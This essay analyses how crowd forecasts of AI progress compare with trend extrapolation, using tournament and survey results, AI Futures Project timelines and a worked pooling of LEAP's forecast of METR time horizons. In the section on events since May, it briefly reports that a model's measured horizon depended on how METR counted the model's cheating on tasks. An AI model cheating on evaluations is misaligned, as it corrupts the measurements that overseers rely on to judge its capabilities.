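Without some safeguard of this kind, weights learned over a long calm period will be wrong when the pace of progress changes. Suppose that a crowd's typical error is one doubling, a trend line's is half a doubling, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The best weights are then 20% for the crowd and 80% for the trend, which give an expected squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for equal weights. If the pace then rises so that the trend line is 1.9 doublings too low after a year, while the crowd adjusts correctly, the old weights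 give an expected squared error of 2.5 and equal weights give 1.2. Even if the organiser had learned the calm-period weights perfectly, they would be better than equal weights on average only if the chance of such a break was below about 8%.

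## How crowds and simple extrapolation have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk provides one comparison of forecasters with simple rules. It ran from June to October, so participants finished shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts on those 38 questions with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

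Most of the trend lines' apparent success here may have little to do with AI. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. AI benchmark scores change quickly, but the institute says the two rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute's summary gives no separate comparison for the AI questions, but we can infer that the no-change rule would have done badly on them, even though it nearly matched the medians across all 38 questions. AI progressed faster than the participants expected, and they expected some progress, so a forecast of no change must have been even further off. We can't infer how the trend rule would have done, because its forecast depends on which trend one extends and from what date.

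*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts of the inputs to AI with Epoch's estimates, which extend historical trends. Its figures imply that algorithms become 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient each year on Epoch's estimates, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times on the superforecasters' and 1.4 to 1.7 times on the experts'. Epoch estimated that spending on training would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters said 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. So the crowd expected a sharp slowdown from the trend. But inputs don't translate directly into benchmark scores, so this gives only a hint and can't replace the missing comparison.

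### Four misses or one

The institute reports the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concern language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth concerns the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The last two columns show the two groups' probabilities pooled by log odds, then extremised by a factor of 1.5.

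| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Pooled | Extremised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 30.6% | 22.6% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 15.8% | 9.0% |

Extremising made the pooled forecast worse on all four questions. It raised the Brier score on the Olympiad question from 0.91 to 0.98, and on three of the four it produced a lower probability than even the superforecasters had given. An organiser who extremised, following the standard advice for geopolitical crowds, would have lost most of what the experts added. However, all four pooled forecasts were below 50% for events that happened, and extremising always hurts in that case, so the results cover only one kind of error.

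To judge how bad the misses were, suppose each figure is the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, every value from 0% to 100% would be equally likely, so the average over many questions would be 50%. For four independent outcomes, the chance that the probabilities add up to s or less is s⁴/4!, provided that s is at most 1. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389, which gives a chance of about 0.1%. For the experts, the chance is about 4%.

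But if a single surprise drove all four outcomes, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in ten, and as badly as the experts about one time in four. One good generation of language models would raise all three benchmark scores together, and would help with Olympiad problems too. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two calculations, so the superforecasters may have judged AI poorly or may just have been a bit unlucky.

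It is also unclear why the experts did better on AI. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts knew something the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it. Different experts answered in each field, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

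### The 2025 survey

A more recent crowd did much better on benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an AI Digest survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
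|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, a forecast of no change would have missed by 26 to 48 points, while the crowd's largest miss was 20 points. This is strong evidence that the crowd knew something beyond the starting scores, though a no-change forecast is easy to beat in a field known to be moving fast.

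The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect largely because of timing. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, with a score that the organisers put at about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues point out that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The early median was therefore at least 17 points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after o3 was announced. If the survey had closed in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been another example of forecasters underestimating AI.

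The RE-Bench result is also inexact. It is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

Cybench and revenue were the two worst misses, and in both cases the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast was 62%, a rise of 1.11 in log odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% would have given 71%, cutting the miss from 20 points to 11.

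The survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for nearly half of the miss on a log scale. Epoch thinks the old figure can't be the whole explanation, because many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Simple extrapolation failed here too, so pooling the crowd's forecast with a trend line based on earlier growth would not have prevented the error.

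These errors also make the forecasts less independent. If an organiser gives 421 people the same wrong number, they all start with the same error, and so does a trend model based on that number.

The survey's respondents did worse on questions about risk, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. But OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to resolve the third question as ambiguous. Leaving it out improves the score to 0.14, so with this few questions, whether the crowd looks skilled depends on how the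 organisers resolve one of them.

### A fitted trend on the same benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) allows a direct comparison of crowd and trend forecasts on AI. It appeared in February, a few weeks after the survey closed, and extrapolated past performance to January 2026 on three of the survey's benchmarks. For two of them, it gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort developers put into prompts and tools to improve a model's performance. The table uses the high-elicitation forecasts.

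| Benchmark | Crowd | Trend | Equal average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 64% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly closer than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the crowd was far closer on RE-Bench. Dividing each error by how much the score actually rose from the survey's starting value makes the errors comparable across the three benchmarks. The crowd's average error is then 25% of the rise, the trend's is 44%, and an equally weighted average of the two forecasts has an average error of 35%.

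The equal average's error is exactly halfway between the crowd's and the trend's because both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two benchmarks. The average was more accurate than the worse source but never more accurate than the better one, as with the forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Three cases are too few to infer that the crowd's and the trend's errors are highly correlated, since two unrelated forecasts would err in the same direction on all three about one time in eight. But we would expect this result if both started from the same published scores.

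The choice between low and high elicitation matters more than the choice between crowd and trend. The low forecasts were 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench, and both missed by 27 points. The survey asked for the best score anyone would achieve, so high elicitation is the fairer comparison. A sensible analyst would probably have chosen it beforehand, but that choice requires human judgement. The paper also warned that its model did not account for developers letting systems use much more computation on each task, which could raise scores further. On RE-Bench, the trend forecast for reaching a score of 1, the level of the expert reference solutions, was around December 2026, about a year too late.

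### Earlier questions on Metaculus

A tournament that began before either of these has more resolved AI questions. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy and deadlines from six months to over six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analyst's study of the platform's combined forecasts as they stood when each question closed. The conclusions were the analyst's, not the organisation's.

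Taken together, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because opposite errors in different kinds of question cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, but that could be chance. An organiser who measured bias across all 69 questions would have found nothing to correct, even though correction could have improved most of the forecasts.

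Some of the questions were only loosely related to AI. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations rather than train AI models. Others were about the number of new papers over about six months, which can depend on when conference deadlines fall.

The crowd's AI forecasts narrowly beat chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all of Metaculus's questions about quantities. The log score is higher when a forecast put more probability density on the true value, and a uniform distribution over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the AI forecasts did better than that. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below the crowd's 10% quantile more often than between its 10% and 50% quantiles, but if the crowd were calibrated, it would fall in the second range four times as often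 as in the first.

Metaculus's analysis of 152 AI questions, which the analyst also describes, was more favorable and found the forecasts significantly better than chance, though less accurate than the site's average. Neither analysis compared the crowd with a fitted trend. A uniform distribution is much easier to beat than a line through last year's scores, so the 69 questions add a lot to the record of crowds on AI but almost nothing to the comparison of crowds with trends.

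Sarma and colleagues describe a smaller experiment, overlapping with the tournament's later years, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. They report that performance on MATH ended up in the far upper tail of the forecasts. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts, and those from Hypermind, a rival platform, were furthest below the results.

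### Early results from the expert panel

The expert panel LEAP has been running only since 2025, and few of its questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes one that is nearly settled. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected five years later. Because the question is about the best score, the answer for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

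A reader of the post objected that the set contains only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so the reader counted GPT-5.2's gain as just two. The reader is right that such a small set makes the measurement noisy. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and taking the best result from several models makes a lucky high score more likely. The median expert probably underestimated AI's ability and certainly underestimated the top score, which is what the question asked for, luck included.

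Early results can also mislead because a forecast of the best score by a deadline can be proved too low at any time, but too high only once the deadline has passed. Until then, a list of settled questions will contain only underestimates. LEAP's forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, for example, can't be proved too high until the year ends. METR's estimate of about 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview came close to that forecast in May, with more than seven months left.

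LEAP also asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, and a later result has not settled the question. Good Judgment reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has claimed that AI has probably matched superforecasters, while noting that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim and calls the comparison fundamentally flawed.

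If the institute is right, AI has come close to the milestone about two years before the superforecasters' median date, but it has only drawn level, and the milestone requires a win. Some of the superforecasters had also warned that a win could come by chance, because the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks. It would be a mistake to count this as another underestimate before the institute has new human forecasts to compare with.

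### Why the records differ

Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark progress in 2022, but a different crowd was roughly right in 2025. One explanation is that the 2022 crowd was forecasting two or three years ahead and the 2025 crowd only one. If people underestimate yearly progress by a fixed amount, their error will be two or three times as large after two or three years. The time span probably matters, but LEAP's experts missed badly on a question that had only a year to run, and forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were about as accurate two years ahead as they were less than a year ahead.

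A better-supported explanation is that the crowds were made up of different people. AI Digest found its respondents mostly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People with such views will tend to forecast high benchmark scores. The clearest evidence that the choice of forecasters matters is from 2022, when experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, and the experts gave the four AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Similarly, in Steinhardt's experiment, Metaculus and Hypermind forecast the same benchmarks with different results.

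This doesn't mean an organiser should simply recruit people who expect fast progress. Within the 2025 survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher scores on FrontierMath but were no more accurate overall than everyone else. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, appeared by name on the leaderboard, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413. Expecting fast progress improves a forecast when the crowd is too cautious, and the three did especially well on Cybench, where the crowd's forecast was too low. But it makes a forecast worse when the crowd is about right. The 10th-placed forecaster did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

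We also can't tell from the leaderboard which forecasters will do well next time. Cotra came third in 2025, and her January 2026 forecast of time horizons looked far too low within weeks. Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament didn't help identify whose long-run views deserve trust either. The AI Futures Project remarks that if a crowd with a median date of 2030 gets its benchmark forecasts about right, we are "naively" on track for 2030, but people with later dates did just as well.

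The choice of questions also explains part of the difference. All four AI results that the institute reports from 2022 measure performance on tests, where Metaculus's crowd also forecast too low. If the tournament had resolved a dozen questions about supercomputers and research papers, the same participants might have looked too optimistic. The analyst who studied the Metaculus tournament tentatively suggested that AI improves faster than people expect on well-defined tests, while its effects on the world lag behind. The 2025 survey fits this poorly. Its crowd was about right on tests and overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem (2% forecast, about 0.6% actual), but it underestimated revenue by half. Epoch suspects that people forecast effects on the world less well because they have less good data to extrapolate from. That would make errors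 larger in either direction, so it fits both the overestimate of public concern and the underestimate of revenue.

Luck is harder to rule out than any of these. A crowd that forecast in 2022 could not have known how much ChatGPT would increase interest and investment in AI, and most people who forecast for 2025 had already seen o3. Epoch notes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because a single underlying ability drives them all. If the errors on the five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, they amount to about 1.7 independent tests. If AI had progressed more slowly that year, the same 421 people might have overestimated the scores on all five.

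### How much weight a trend has earned

We can estimate weights for AI forecasts from the outcomes of only three benchmarks, which both the crowd and the trend forecast in early 2025. With each error measured as a share of the benchmark's rise, the weights that would have minimised the squared error are 0.99 for the crowd and 0.01 for the trend. Without RE-Bench, they are −4.4 for the crowd and 5.4 for the trend. Neither pair is reliable enough to use. By the earlier formula, weights estimated from three independent outcomes produce forecasts with, on average, twice the error variance of forecasts made with the best weights, and these three outcomes are not independent.

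So equal weights remain the sensible starting point, and the rest of the record gives some reasons not to give the trend much less than an equal share. Median forecasts from a large group of skilled people did not beat extrapolation across 38 questions. The crowds of 2021 to 2023 mostly forecast benchmark scores that were too low, and the 2022 participants expected inputs to grow much more slowly than their trend. Including a trend forecast would have moved such forecasts in the right direction. It would have helped the 2025 crowd little, since that crowd's forecast was almost the same as the trend's on SWE-bench Verified and much better on RE-Bench.

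The case for raising the trend's weight above one half is weaker. It would rest on the 2022 result, which comes mostly from outside AI, or on the crowds' past caution, which may not last because forecasters have had time to learn from it. In 2022 the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts about AI, but by spring 2026 their median date for eight-hour software tasks was earlier than the experts'. Weights or corrections based on the 2022 rankings would still have treated the superforecasters as the more cautious group.

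In several tournaments, crowds underestimated AI progress, but these results are not independent evidence for correcting crowds upwards. Steinhardt's experiment, the later years of the Metaculus tournament and the 2022 tournament overlap in time. Two of them share a benchmark, MATH, and all of them covered the same surge in language models. It might be fairer to count two episodes, the surge up to 2024 and the reasoning models of 2025. Benchmark forecasts were clearly too low in the first and mixed in the second. With two independent outcomes, correcting the crowd's bias would improve the next forecast only if that bias exceeded 71% of the crowd's typical error.

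## One AI capability question worked through

The AI Futures Project combines models with human judgement in two stages and publishes enough detail for outsiders to follow both. In August 2026 its forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, they extrapolate METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

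The uplift method is easy to reproduce in its simplest form, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once an Automated Coder exists. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the forecasters derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027.

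Each forecaster then weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the model uses those weights to average the methods' probabilities for each date. The forecasters then adjust the result by judgement. Halstead thought the model too confident, so he cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his a month earlier, and became slightly more confident because the three methods, which he considered independent, had given almost the same answer.

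That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods and all three feed into the same simulation. The forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

The forecasts needed revising within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The update keeps only the simulated histories that match the new estimate and compares them with several simpler extrapolations. The remaining simulations give a median of February 2027 for a system that could replace all of a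 company's human AI researchers, while the simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The simulated date deserves some suspicion because it comes from runs the model had rated improbable, and a model that was wrong about the speed-up may also be wrong about what follows.

Adjusting a model's forecast by judgement has a mixed record here too. Lifland had moved an older model's median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to replace human researchers, a harder job, in 2027, before either of those dates.

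Groups that pool people's forecasts usually take a median. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI Digest survey uses the median of its forecasters' medians. LEAP also reports medians. The AI Futures Project states a rule for pooling its models but not its forecasters, who publish separate forecasts. None of these groups uses a fixed formula to combine crowd forecasts with a trend, although this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

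### Pooling the panel with a trend

LEAP's question about the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 is a good one to try. The median expert said 3.4 hours, starting from a record of 1.5 hours on 20 April, which left 255 days. If the horizon doubles every d days, the trend forecast is

1.5 × 2^(255/d) hours.

The result depends heavily on d. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or 128 days. It came out in May, so an April forecast shouldn't normally use it. But a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already calculated 125 days from models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which gives nearly the same forecast.

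The other two rates in the table are METR's estimated doubling times for 50% horizons: about seven months since 2019, taken here as 207 days, and 89 days since 2024. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, so these rates are reasonable for testing how sensitive the answer is, but they shouldn't replace a rate fitted to the measure the question uses.

| Doubling time | Trend forecast | Pooled equally with the experts' 3.4 hours |
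|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4.2 months | 6.0 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 89 days | 11 hours | 6.1 hours |

The last column uses the geometric mean because horizons grow exponentially. If the trend gets weight w, the pooled forecast is 3.4^(1 − w) × 6.0^w hours. Equal weights remain the default. Giving the trend a quarter of the weight would yield 3.9 hours, and three quarters would yield 5.2.

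Changing the doubling time therefore moves the pooled forecast more than changing the weight between a quarter and three quarters does. The weight still matters at the extremes, since ignoring one source altogether gives either 3.4 or 6.0 hours. But an organiser choosing between 40% and 60% for the trend should work on the doubling time instead. The choice of crowd hardly matters, since using the superforecasters' 3.5 hours gives a pooled forecast of 4.6 hours and using the public's 3 hours gives 4.2.

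The trend forecast depends on the starting date as well as the rate. The calculation starts the line at 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey opened, but the model that set this record must have existed earlier. If it came out two months before the survey opened, the line should start at its release date, which raises the forecast from 6.0 hours to 8.3.

### Adding a range

A forecast of 4.5 hours needs a range around it, which is easiest to work out in doublings. The trend forecast has at least three sources of error. One is the pace. If 207 and 89 days mark the ends of an 80% range, the horizon will double between 1.2 and 2.9 times by the end of the year, which implies a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings. METR's estimate for the starting model could also be wrong, and so could its estimate for whichever model holds the record in December. Half a doubling for each is plausible if 80%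 horizons are about as noisy as 50% horizons. Together these come to

√(0.64² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.95 doublings.

The panel's uncertainty should come from the panellists, who can give a low and a high estimate along with their median. Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon can serve as a stand-in. Its 20% quantile was about 15 hours and its 80% quantile about 40, which implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. Since her forecast looked too low within weeks, it seems wise to allow for more uncertainty. Rounding the standard deviation to one doubling for both sources keeps the arithmetic simple and avoids implying that either figure is precise.

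The panel and trend forecasts differ by 0.81 doublings. An equal mixture of them has a variance of 1 + (0.81/2)², so its standard deviation is 1.08 doublings. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median, or a factor of 2.6, which gives 1.7 to 12 hours around a median of 4.5. Averaging the quantiles instead of the probabilities gives 1.9 to 11 hours. The methods nearly agree because the gap between the two forecasts is smaller than the uncertainty of either.

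The mixture puts about 7% probability below 1.5 hours, which is probably too high, because a record can go down only if METR lowers an old estimate. This is possible, since METR corrected a mistake in its measurements in March 2026.

A range also allows the forecast to be compared with a prediction market. On 19 April, the day before the survey opened, traders in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* gave an 86% chance that METR would report an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. With the spreads assumed here, the panel's median implies 57%, the trend 84% and the mixture 71%. The market, which uses play money, was much closer to the trend than to the panel.

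### A measurement in the middle of the survey

On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was enough for a yes on the three-hour question. The market's Brier score would be 0.02, the trend's 0.03, the mixture's 0.09 and the panel's 0.18. This is one outcome, and traders may have already heard about the model, so it is weak evidence about which forecast to trust next time.

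The record had doubled in 18 days. On a log scale, that was nearly nine tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December. AI itself hadn't improved that fast. Naam dates the model to early 2026, and METR says it can publish a measurement long after starting it. METR also skips some releases, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. So the 1.5 hours that LEAP gave its panel was the published record, which probably lagged behind the best existing model.

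An organiser shouldn't quietly replace the April forecast, because a forecast that changes after the news can't be scored fairly. But readers will want an updated forecast, and the organiser can make one in several ways.

The most cautious approach is to rule out everything below 3.1 hours and rescale the rest of the mixture. This raises the median from 4.5 to 6.1 hours. It also raises the trend's share of the mixture from 50% to 60%, because the trend had given less probability to the values now ruled out.

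This ignores how early the result came. Reaching 3.1 hours in May leaves 237 days for further progress, and a doubling every 4.2 months from there gives 11.2 hours by the end of the year. The experts' original forecast implied a doubling every 216 days. If they still expected that pace, they would now forecast 6.6 hours, and the pooled forecast would be 8.6. But some may have expected one strong model and then little change, in which case 3.4 hours was their forecast for the year and needs only a small increase. Asking them again would be better than guessing which they meant.

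Measurement error is a reason not to raise the forecast all the way to 8.6 hours. Record measurements tend to be ones that erred high, and if METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is half a doubling too high, the model's true horizon is about 2.2 hours. A forecast between 6.1 and 8.6 hours seems reasonable, which is well above the April forecast but still inside its range.

### What has happened since May

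METR added no model to its tracker between 8 May and mid-August. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the horizon depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. Its November revision changed the tasks. Other figures exist, but it is hard to tell what they imply for this question.

GPT-6 Astra's reported work week, for example, is far above every forecast discussed here if it means 40 hours at 80% success. If it means 40 hours at 50% success, the comparison depends on the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. In April the record at 80% was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times as long. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5 hours, close to the original pooled forecast. The ratio could easily have changed since April, because it depends on the steepness of the curve that METR fits.

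Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted Anthropic's capability index into task lengths, so his estimate is another model-based forecast and can't resolve the question. Even the settled part of the record is a little unclear, because Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours rather than METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. The difference is 0.37 doublings, nearly as large as the gap between the trend forecast and the pooled one.

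A deeper problem is that the fitted curve relies on METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without that assumption. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

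This matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% one, because the 80% horizon crossed the easy stretch more recently. If it doubled every 4.2 months to reach 1.5 hours, it would have been at 2 minutes in spring 2024 and at 30 minutes in autumn 2025. Much of the recent data behind the fast trend would then come from a period when horizons were unusually easy to lengthen, which would make the trend forecast of 6.0 hours too high. Mythos Preview's result is evidence against this, since it came after the easy stretch and was above the trend line. The argument and the result are compatible if AI systems began improving faster just as the tasks became harder.

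According to Newsroom America, AI models designed new evaluations in one of the open-ended tests that METR added in November, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If METR counted such work towards the time horizon, the record could fall even while AI systems were improving. A forecast about the original software tasks would then be scored on a different mix of tasks.

### The steps in order

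1. Fix the question before asking anyone. For this one, the organiser should state the success rate, the task suite, the page that will supply the answer and the day on which someone will read it. The wording should also cover runs with cheating, and say whether a model counts if it comes out in December but METR publishes its horizon in January. A commenter on the Manifold market expected the question to be cancelled, doubting that METR would keep publishing figures from a suite that models had outgrown. A fallback can prevent this. If METR replaces the suite, the organiser can multiply the new record by the ratio of the old to the new estimate for a model measured on both. This works only if the change affects all models about equally, which METR's last change of suite did not.

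2. Collect forecasts privately, before anyone on the panel sees the trend forecast. Each person should give a median, a 10% quantile and a 90% quantile, and name the evidence that mattered most. Everyone should start from the same record, with the date of the model that set it and a list of newer models still waiting for a measurement. The organiser should also record when each answer arrives. If a result like Mythos Preview's comes out during the survey, the answers from before and after can then be pooled separately.

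3. Choose the models and the pooling rule before opening the panel's answers. Here that means a line from the current record, a doubling time fitted to 80% horizons, equal weights on a log scale and a mixture for the range. The organiser should name the alternative doubling times at the same point. Otherwise, someone who has seen the panel's 3.4 hours could obtain anything from 3.5 to 6.1 by choosing a convenient trend, while truthfully claiming to have used equal weights. If a person may adjust the result afterwards, the adjustment and its reason should go on record as a separate forecast.

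4. Publish the parts beside the pooled forecast. A reader who sees only 4.5 hours can't tell whether the panel and the trend agreed on it or whether one said 2 hours and the other 10. Publishing the parts also allows others to pool them differently later. The Forecasting Research Institute could compare the crowd with the trend in its 2022 tournament only because it could score the two separately.

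5. Score every part as well as the pooled forecast, using the scale chosen in advance. On a log scale, the pooled forecast of 4.5 hours will be closer than both the panel and the trend only if the result is between 3.9 and 5.2 hours. By the mixture's own probabilities, the chance of that is about 15%. So one of the two sources will probably beat the pooled forecast, and the organiser shouldn't drop the other source because of it. The scores should go into a file with those from earlier questions, along with a note of which questions the same model release settled.
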